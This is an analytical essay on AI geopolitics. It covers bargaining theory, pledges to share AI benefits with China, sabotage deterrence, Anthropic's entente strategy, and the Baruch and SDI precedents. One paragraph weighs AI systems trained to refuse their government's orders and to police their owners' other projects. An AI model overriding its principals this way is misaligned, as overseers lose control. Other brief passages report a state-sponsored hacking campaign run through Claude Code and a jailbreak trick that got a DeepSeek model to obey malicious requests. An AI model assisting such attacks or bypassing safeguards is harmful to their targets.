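*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies states that bargain over territory, which is valuable in itself and also helps its owner win the next war. Chips and model weights resemble territory in this respect. Fearon proves that the two states never fight as long as a small transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly, even though each concession makes the next demand harder for the weaker state to resist. The stronger state takes a little territory at a time, and the weaker one always prefers losing it to going to war.

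The result changes if the odds of winning a war jump. Fearon imagines two states separated by a river, where whichever state crosses it can quickly conquer the other. The weaker state may fight over the first strip of land on its bank, because losing it would mean losing everything.

The earlier calculation gives the same contrast when power shifts without any transfer. In the table below, the rival's chance of winning falls from 50% to zero over six periods, and the leader hands over everything in each period.

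| Period | Rival's chance of winning | Worth of fighting | Worth of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.340 | 0.343 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.270 | 0.280 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 22% | 0.120 | 0.127 |
| 6 | 13% | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| 7 onwards | 0% | Less than nothing | Whatever the leader gives |

The rival never finds it worthwhile to fight. The leader also does better without a war, because it gets everything from the seventh period onwards. At the start, that is worth 0.53 to the leader, compared with 0.4 from a war.

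Now suppose the rival keeps its 50% chance through the sixth period and then loses all of it. It accepts the leader's gifts for five periods and attacks in the sixth, because fighting is then worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.1. The gifts only postpone the war, so a leader that could foresee this would have no reason to make them.

So a sharing pledge can keep the peace if the lead grows slowly, because every payment arrives while the rival could still fight. It may not reassure the rival, though, because in the table the rival is paid well to become helpless. Fearon remarks that a weak enough state may choose to "go out of business" without a fight. A government that cares about controlling its own future might resist much earlier than the calculations imply.

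Most evidence so far favours the slow version for AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improved military power gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level, so only a very fast leap could give anyone a decisive advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China off guard, but IAPS thinks such a breakthrough would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. It also doubts that an early superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal before the other side acted, because a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks.

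Nuclear deterrence could nevertheless turn a slow technical lead into a sudden political one. China can deter an attack as long as a handful of its warheads would get through. American AI might learn to track half of China's submarines and mobile launchers without making China much less safe, but tracking the last few would remove nearly all of its protection. As with the river in Fearon's example, a small further advance would cause a large shift in power, so slow progress would not reassure a Chinese general who saw the Americans getting close.

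Both sides would also have to agree on how far ahead the leader is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. If Washington thinks China's later chance of success is 45%, it will think an offer of everything today is enough. If Beijing puts that chance at 20%, the same offer is worth 0.19 to it, and it attacks.

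### Seven ways to bind a leader

Most proposals for making sharing pledges credible rely on the leader losing something if it breaks its promise, so they become less effective as the leader has less to fear.

Washington could make its promises more believable by making modest AI commitments now and keeping them. A state usually protects its reputation because it will need partners later. But Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings can't keep them honest, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. A leader with a decisive advantage could likewise break its promises without fear of retaliation. Its record would also come from years when it needed cooperation, so that record would give China little evidence of how the leader behaves when it doesn't.

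A treaty gives domestic opponents of a breach a public commitment to cite, but no police force enforces it. In 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Domestic protection might survive a decisive American advantage, because courts, voters and members of Congress could still insist on keeping a treaty after China had lost the means to do so. However, Katzke and Futerman expect that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain so much power at home that democratic checks might not survive.

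**Phased and reversible steps.** China could pause its frontier laboratories without dismantling them and restart if the Americans cheated. Stafford and Trager's bargain relies on the same threat. The option to restart protects China as long as it can do so before the American lead becomes insurmountable. If AI research sped up tenfold, however, the pause would not be reversible in practice, because a three-month delay in restarting would set China back by two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

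**Escrowed assets.** The leader could place assets with a neutral party and lose them if it broke its promise. To deter the leader, the assets would have to be worth at least as much as it would gain by breaking the promise. By abandoning a permanent 40% share, the leader saves 0.4 in every period, and with δ at 0.9 those savings are worth 4 in total, four times everything the two states divide in one period. If a period is a year and the prize is an economy transformed by AI, no existing pool of assets is large enough. A smaller escrow may not change much. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had about $300 billion of reserves where Western governments could freeze them, and it kept fighting after they did. A dominant leader could also take the escrow back from whichever small country was holding it.

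If Chinese investors owned part of an American AI company and the US government seized their shares, other foreign shareholders would be frightened. That would seriously deter seizure while the company needs foreign capital. But the host country's law decides what the shares are worth, and a state with a decisive advantage would no longer need foreign investors. Equity protects better against smaller betrayals, such as a company quietly cutting its payments, because American shareholders would lose money too, and they could sue and vote.

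**Verification.** Inspectors and monitoring devices can show whether a state is keeping a promise, but someone still has to punish a breach. Once the United States had a decisive advantage, China might be certain that its share was not coming and still be unable to respond. Verification is far more useful for promises about what the leader will not build, since China would learn of a breach while it could still respond. Even then, better information does not always calm people. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If inspections confirmed that an American system was about to locate every Chinese submarine, they would bring the crisis forward.

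**Limits built into the AI.** Developers could train the leader's strongest systems to refuse orders to attack a state that had kept the deal, or to keep giving that state its share of the benefits whatever a later president said. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. Unlike the other devices, this one need not weaken as the leader gets stronger, because the leader's strength would come from the same systems that contain the limits.

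Building limits into the AI system itself is the least developed way to make the promise binding. China would have to confirm that the limits were real and that no hidden instruction could switch them off, and nobody can yet do that by examining a large model. The United States could also retrain the system or build a second one without the limits. To prevent this, the first system would have to police its owners' other projects, and a government that agreed to that would give up much of its control over AI. Solving the technical problems before anyone got far ahead could change the whole argument, but a rival cannot plan on that.

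If the lead grew slowly and remained partial, several of these devices together might be enough, because the leader would still need trade, capital and allies, and the rival could still hurt it. If the lead were sudden and total, only built-in limits would constrain the leader, and they don't exist yet.

Fearon sees a solution that needs no promise, in which the rising state gives away some of its new strength before the rival decides whether to attack. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours make compensating gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. The modern equivalent is a joint project in which states share model weights, chips and veto power. The commitment problem is therefore an argument against replacing power sharing with benefit sharing, but not against power sharing itself.

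### Restraint

Several writers conclude that a leader can reassure its rival only by not seeking dominance. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals were unaware of the stakes, the project stayed secret, or the rivals believed they could win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Advocates of racing also cannot assume that Beijing is ignorant, because their own case rests on governments knowing what superintelligence would mean. A close race leaves the rival with hope of winning, but then the leader may lose.

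Advocates of racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates their view with payoffs of 3 each if both countries hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Under these payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the payoffs are wrong. A race that could end in a decisive advantage could also start a war, produce a system that nobody can control, or concentrate power so much that the winner's own democracy collapses. Holding back together would then be better than racing alone. With the 3 and the 4 swapped, each country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. They call this a *trust dilemma* and propose verification as the remedy.

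Restraint avoids the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power that causes it. If the rival's chance of winning stays at 50%, its threat to fight will be as strong next year as it is today, so it will still be in the leader's own interest to offer the rival at least 0.4.

Rivals may be unable to check whether the leader is keeping its promise. Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and have few ties to the rest of the economy, two conditions under which arms control has worked before. That is doubtful in 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to millions of customers and train new ones in the same datacentres. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a less demanding test. The two governments would agree in advance to stop particular work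 if certain warning signs appeared, such as a jump in the share of AI research that AI does by itself or an unusual rise in chip use. Wagman, who formerly led Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts that verification will never be perfect and wants cheating to be detectable and burdensome enough that neither side finds it worthwhile.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to AGI* predicts that incentives will favour speed until governments have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. However, another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that shared risks to survival could create conditions for the United States and China to cooperate.

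### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two countries would both choose to pause, even if neither trusts the other or cares about its welfare. Each can race, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, which slows it down but makes its AI as safe as possible. The outcome depends on how far one country leads the other, how much better winning is than losing, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and how sure the countries are about what building it requires.

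If both rival states think losing control of AI would be terrible enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it too little, both race, most likely when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, in some cases each would pause if it expected the other to, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. American and Chinese AI systems are only months apart, which in this model is when racing is most tempting.

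A simplified version of the model, with invented odds, shows how a sharing pledge affects the choice to race. Suppose each country wins half the time if both pause, and one that races against a pausing rival wins 90% of the time. If the loser gets nothing, racing is the better choice unless losing control would be about twice as bad as winning is good. If the loser gets 30% of the winner's payoff, losing control need only be about 1.1 times as bad for pausing to be the better choice. Roussel and colleagues find the same tendency in the full model, where a pause becomes easier as the winner's gain over the loser shrinks.

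A promise to the loser could help bring about a moratorium if the loser believed it. The promise might help more if the two countries were already pausing on other grounds and needed another reason.

Roussel and colleagues admit there seems to be limited room for a moratorium at present. They rely on perceptions of the danger continuing to rise, and cite expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that these perceptions are rising. The countries in their model can't attack each other, so the model is a better guide to fear of losing control than to fear of domination.

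### Deterrence

Fearon points out that the rival has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give in to the leader's new demands, it would keep its bargaining power and would not need to attack this year. Mutual assured AI malfunction, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, is an attempt to supply that commitment. A state that can sabotage the leader's datacentres at any point before superintelligence arrives does not have to do so at the first sign of danger, but it can no longer make this threat once the leader is invulnerable.

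Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the coercive one, and threatening to sabotage its project preserves some balance of power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to making peace depend on threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

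Deterrence also has running costs. Powell describes a second cause of war, in which a state fights because defending itself forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. If China had to match every American advance to keep its threat of sabotage credible, it might eventually reason the same way.

In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (later published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*), Burdette and Demelash examine how far leaders would act on such calculations. They draw on past power shifts and cases of nuclear proliferation to list the factors that push leaders towards a strike. They judge an attack most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being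 first. Powell's model predicts war under these conditions. Burdette and Demelash add that uncertainty could make the pressure to strike especially strong, but that leaders may also hesitate to take great risks against a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs have this effect on officials' advice. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought that being first brought a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants did not have to act on their advice, but the exercises suggest that talk of a decisive advantage can itself make a preventive attack more likely.

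Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose another response in a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can survive the transition to AGI whoever gets there first. They favour this over concentrating on winning the race or slowing it down. The proposal draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

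In the formula, resilience raises *p'*, the chance that a state can still defend itself after falling behind. Frelinger and Mueller write about resilience for the United States, but it would reassure China in the same way. With the numbers used earlier, China attacks if it expects to be helpless later and waits if it expects to keep a 45% chance of defending itself. The gifts most likely to reassure it are therefore those that help it survive American dominance, such as tools for protecting its nuclear command systems or finding flaws in its own software. Money and medicines would not change *p'*. American officials still have a reason to prefer giving money and medicines, because the United States would give up whatever chance it had of escaping China's deterrent if it provided tools that kept that deterrent secure.

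## The case for keeping the lead and sharing from strength

Many people in Washington and the AI industry would object to helping China keep its deterrent secure. They think the democracies should get well ahead in AI first and then share the benefits on their own terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the fullest case for this in a series of essays beginning in 2024.

### The entente strategy

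In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of the benefits (the carrot) to countries that support it and its aim of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would have fewer friends. Eventually it would be in their interest to "give up competing with democracies" and receive the same benefits as everyone else, rather than fight a stronger opponent.

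Amodei's main reason for keeping the lead is what dictatorships could do with AI. A repressive government needs people to carry out its orders, and some of them refuse, but AI systems doing the same work might never refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei adds that a balance of power would not solve this, because each side could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI with which to resist. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to reject restraint even if it would reassure China.

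Another argument for keeping the lead is safety. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the two countries were roughly even, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology. He said a lead of a few years would give the democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

Armstrong and colleagues' model supports Amodei on this point. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so doubling the lead doubles safety. Lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.6, as full compensation for lost income did in the earlier example, raises safety by half. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.22. Doubling the lead raises it to 0.44, and adding the compensation raises it to 0.67. A lead and a sharing pledge therefore complement each other, as long as the rival can race but not attack.

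But a lead makes nobody safer unless the leader uses it to slow down. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes a good and a bad scenario for the year 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", which suggests that American companies are not using much of it to be cautious.

### Chips first

Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might then pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, and they might turn a temporary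 lead into a lasting one. In a footnote, Amodei says the goal is to stop China from gaining military dominance, while everyone, including China, should enjoy the gains in science and medicine.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made this case to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor under Washington's control. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, with output probably a hundred times larger. He urged the government to keep denying China chips as good as Nvidia's H200 and to tighten allied controls on chipmaking tools. He also asked it to consider barring Chinese companies from American frontier models, as Anthropic had already done with majority-Chinese-owned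 companies.

In the 2028 paper, Anthropic also calls a lead in AI a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, and thinks talks with China on AI safety will go best when the United States is far ahead. The lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic does not explain what Beijing would get in return.

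Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) is the newest version of this argument and offers more than earlier ones, at least to coalition members. It compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, defend one another, and harmonise drug approvals so that new medicines spread faster. The coalition would start with democracies and admit any country that met its standards, ideally the whole world. The proposal resembles O'Keefe's Chips for Peace but adds mutual defence and a political test for entry. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China's government could join only by giving up tools it already uses to censor and watch its people.

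A coalition also has practical benefits for the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. It estimates that a one-year delay costs an American datacentre more than doubling its electricity price would, so an ally that can supply power sooner is valuable.

### Two proposals at the G7

On 17 June 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort on global AI standards at the G7 summit in Évian, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, drawing on CNBC's anonymous sources, reports that Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. One source attributed more specific terms to Amodei alone, saying he wanted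 partners to cooperate on *structured access* to frontier models, meaning access through channels the provider controls, and on trade in chips and critical components that excluded China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, but nobody made a binding commitment.

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed "an international forum for discussion" that would set global testing standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. OpenAI's description does not exclude China. The forum would share knowledge about AI systems but not the systems themselves, so the leader would give up little and China would remain as far behind as before. Impartial tests could help Washington and Beijing agree on who is ahead and by how much, which would make it easier to judge whether an offer to share benefits is good enough.

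Structured access gives even partners little security. Nusca (2026), in *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*, reports that Amodei urged G7 leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models five days earlier, and President Macron said that one government could "turn off the switch" for everyone.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed coalition cannot see what happens in laboratories outside it. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten members and non-members alike. Ryan prefers the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He concedes that inspection is hard in biology, where the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001 after a decade of negotiations. Amodei is sceptical about most international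 cooperation on AI, but he thinks rivals might agree on limits on biological weapons because even dictators do not want large bioterrorist attacks.

### Why its holders would not share with China

China's government channels commercial AI into its armed forces and intelligence services, a policy known as military-civil fusion. Chhabra adds that Chinese security laws can compel companies to hand over data and work with the military. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. An American model supplied for hospitals could also end up in military or intelligence use.

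Even controlled access can help an attacker. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. Anthropic could stop the campaign only because the model ran on its own servers.

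Sharing with China could also mean sharing with everyone else, because Chinese laboratories often publish their models' weights and do less to prevent misuse. Anthropic cites an American government test in which a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

The lead also gives Washington leverage, because China badly wants advanced chips and cannot make enough of them. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Once Washington has sold a generation of chips, it can only bargain with the next one. Selling chipmaking tools would weaken its position more, since China could go on producing chips after a deal collapsed. Chhabra expects Beijing to honour any exchange of American technology for Chinese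 raw materials only until it can make everything itself.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes much of this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that armies took decades to absorb electricity, that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology between its civilian and military industries. If AI takes ten years to change the balance of power, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and export controls will give it a motive. Ding also thinks that tighter controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if monitoring devices inside chips become useful for verifying agreements.

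Ding's argument is stronger for armies and factories than for software. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than they did in all of 2025. A hostile government with such a model could have started looking for the same bugs immediately. But better AI also helps defenders, and Ding doubts that attackers will gain more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weakening Chinese competitors, although its ban on Chinese-owned customers costs it sales.

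### What nuclear assistance did

The best statistical evidence that sharing a technology can arm its recipients comes from nuclear energy. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk because it gave governments people and equipment that made a bomb look cheaper and more achievable. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

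Other researchers interpret the record differently. Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), traced the danger to *sensitive* assistance, such as weapon designs, bomb-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Some of Fuhrmann's correlation may also arise because governments that already want a bomb have good reason to ask for a reactor. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), argued that people overstate the link. A nuclear power programme adds to a country's technical capacity, but it also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

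In AI, the closest equivalents of sensitive assistance are probably chipmaking tools, frontier weights and training methods. A model that reads medical scans would count as ordinary help, and large numbers of chips could count as either. Miller's argument challenges the view that sharing gives up leverage, because China would have more to lose from a cut-off if its hospitals and factories ran on American models. Chhabra would answer that Beijing works hard to avoid that kind of dependence.

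Fuhrmann's evidence also concerns countries that had no nuclear weapons and were deciding whether to pursue them. China already has nuclear weapons and AI models close to the frontier. American help would speed up its existing work, and the benefit to its military would depend on how much the help added to what Chinese laboratories could do alone.

### An offer made from dominance

Under an offer to share from strength, China would have to accept the outcome it fears. Patell and Guest's game shows how much this matters. Suppose Beijing sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 60% chance that the United States would use one to subjugate China. Suppose it also puts the chance of the United States gaining that advantage at 40% in a close race and 90% if export controls work as Anthropic hopes. The thresholds are the same as before, 25% without a gift and 40% with one.

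| Situation | Danger Beijing sees | Beijing attacks above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close race, no pledge | 19% | 25% | Waits |
| Long American lead, no pledge | 43% | 25% | Attacks |
| Long American lead, with a pledge | 43% | 40% | Attacks |

In this invented example, the controls frighten Beijing more than the pledge attracts it. A small change in Beijing's view of American intentions would reverse the result. If Beijing put the chance of subjugation at 50%, the danger would be 36%, and it would wait if offered the pledge.

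Amodei's essays would probably push that estimate up. In 2024 he hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union dissolved, in which AI that dictators could not block or censor would help dissidents organise against them. In January 2026 he favoured helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Many Chinese citizens might welcome this, but the Communist Party's leaders would decide whether to take the bargain, and they would see it as a plan to remove them from power.

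The winner would also have to keep wanting to share. In Stafford and Trager's main example, the leader keeps sharing only while its lead is no more than about a fifth of the time left before the breakthrough. A 12-month lead would meet that condition only if the breakthrough were at least five years away, and Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. The lead Anthropic wants would therefore leave the United States with little selfish reason to share its technology. It would be more likely to share medicines, because it would lose little by giving them away.

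Some critics think pursuing the lead is itself dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that believing the first to reach AGI will win makes conflict between the United States and China more likely, possibly over Taiwan. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy harms American security, whatever one's ethics or politics, because nobody knows how to control the AI that the coalition would be racing to build.

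### Better terms instead of reassurance

Defenders of the strategy can answer that China was never open to reassurance. Chhabra told the Senate that the Communist Party does not seek coexistence and wants to dominate the most important technologies. Amodei recalls that American policymakers expected free trade to make China more liberal, and it did not. Amodei also argues that if the democracies stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. On this view, the coalition can only change China's options, by making a fight hopeless and the bargain attractive. Anthropic expects that an overwhelming American lead would itself deter aggression.

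Keeping the lead and sharing from strength makes sense if China's leaders would seek dominance whatever the United States did. The evidence for that is mixed. Chhabra quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "firmly seize the initiative" in AI, while Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is determined to race to superintelligence. Washington has not tried restraint, so neither observation shows how Beijing would respond to it.

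Better terms also depend on trust. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step works only if he believes he will be safe standing still. Amodei's bargain therefore has a commitment problem. China would have to believe that, once it stopped competing, the coalition would keep delivering the benefits and leave the Chinese government in place. The coalition could make its offer more believable by delivering some benefits while China can still compete, but Anthropic wants to secure the lead first.

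## Earlier offers to share a feared technology

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, American and Soviet diplomats argued about whether a leading state should share its technology first or secure its position first. The same dispute arose over missile defence in 1986. Two other bargains, over nuclear reactors and satellite navigation, show how countries respond when another country controls a technology they want to use.

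### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, gave a speech offering to give up the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the text. Under his plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with the world's uranium, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Baruch thought the Authority could recognise cheating only if it knew more than any government, so no one else would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

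Under the plan, countries could benefit from the technology by running research reactors, making radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generating electricity, with uranium that the Authority had treated to make it harder to use in weapons. But the plan mainly offered them a part in controlling the technology, which makes it power sharing more than benefit sharing.

Baruch attached two conditions, saying that a country about to give up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it". First, he wanted the Security Council's five permanent members to lose their power to veto the punishment of anyone who broke the agreement. He argued that a country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but one that seized an Authority plant on its own territory might need 12 months or less, which would leave no time for debate. Second, the United States would keep its bombs, and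 could go on making them, until the control system was working. It would release some of its secrets during the talks, more after ratification, and more once the Authority existed. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the American study that Baruch had adapted, suggested at least four such stages.

The Soviet Union, which did not yet have the weapon, had the same need. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a three-page counter-offer, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons at once, destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out the inspections afterwards.

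| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | All countries put their uranium and dangerous plants under the Authority | All countries ban the bomb, and the United States destroys its stock |
| Step 2 | The Authority shows that it works, with no veto over punishment | Governments negotiate inspections |
| Step 3 | The United States disposes of its bombs and hands over its know-how | The Security Council punishes violators, subject to the veto |
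| Danger if the process stops halfway | Moscow has revealed its mines and laboratories, and Washington still has the bomb | Washington has disarmed, and Moscow may have a secret programme |

Whichever side acted first would have had to trust the other to follow. Negotiators often limit this risk by splitting an exchange into small steps, but that would have been difficult here because the two sides would have been giving up different kinds of things. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, according to figures its government released decades later, and it would still have known how to build more after destroying them. If the Soviet Union had handed its uranium to an international body, it would have lost its route to a first bomb.

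Gromyko set out the Soviet objections to the American plan in a speech to the Security Council on 14 February 1947, printed in the *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He said the plan aimed at a monopoly for one country. He argued that a full control system would inevitably take time to design, so making the ban wait for it would postpone the ban indefinitely, while American factories kept producing bombs that Washington could use to put pressure on other governments. He defended the veto as part of the UN Charter and said that removing it treated the great powers as likely criminals from the start. He did accept that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote.

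The Soviet leaders had moved some way towards accepting inspection by then. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway and published by the Wilson Center, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. The next month Molotov proposed permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed. The order of steps and the veto over punishment remained in dispute.

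At the end of December 1946 the Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the plan was dead by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

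The talks broke down over the order of steps, but a better order might not have saved them. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up, because he was sure that Truman would not give up American weapons. The Americans also had doubts, because they were sending their army home and regarded the bomb as their answer to Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", and that by the middle of 1946 Washington had lost whatever hope it had. They also point out that influential Americans had seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly, which is rare.

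### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet planners had reason to fear even an imperfect shield. If the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads and the shield could stop 90% of those fired, 1,000 would get through in a full Soviet attack. But if the United States struck first and destroyed 95% of the Soviet force on the ground, only 50 of the remaining 500 would get through. The shield would therefore be much more useful to a country that had attacked first than to one under full attack. A shield that could also stop those last 50 would have given the United States something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

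Reagan promised to share his planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), with the Soviet Union. In a June 1986 *Memorandum for the Record*, his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, recorded the plan to make the defence available to the Soviets and the world "once we knew it could work" (Weinberger, 1986). Reagan's officials had not yet decided how to share it. The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared in the National Security Council* from that year list finding a way to share the benefits as one of several tasks, after maintaining congressional funding and avoiding commitments that would constrain the programme. Reagan put his proposals to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in a letter that July. A White House message about the letter, published by the State Department, described SDI as "NOT a bargaining chip".

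Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan addressed two Soviet fears. One was that the United States might use space weapons to attack targets on earth, and he said missiles already did that better. The other was that it might strike first and then use a missile shield to block retaliation. He said the United States had neither the capability nor the intention to do so, and he offered a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and the United States would commit itself in advance to sharing the benefits of defence. He also cited the American offer of 1946 as evidence of good faith, saying that when only the Americans had the bomb, they could have dictated to the whole world but had offered to give it up instead.

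Gorbachev replied that he "could not take the President seriously" on sharing. He said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that handing over its most advanced technology would take a second American revolution. Reagan said he would give up the project himself if he thought the benefits would not be shared. Gorbachev answered that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

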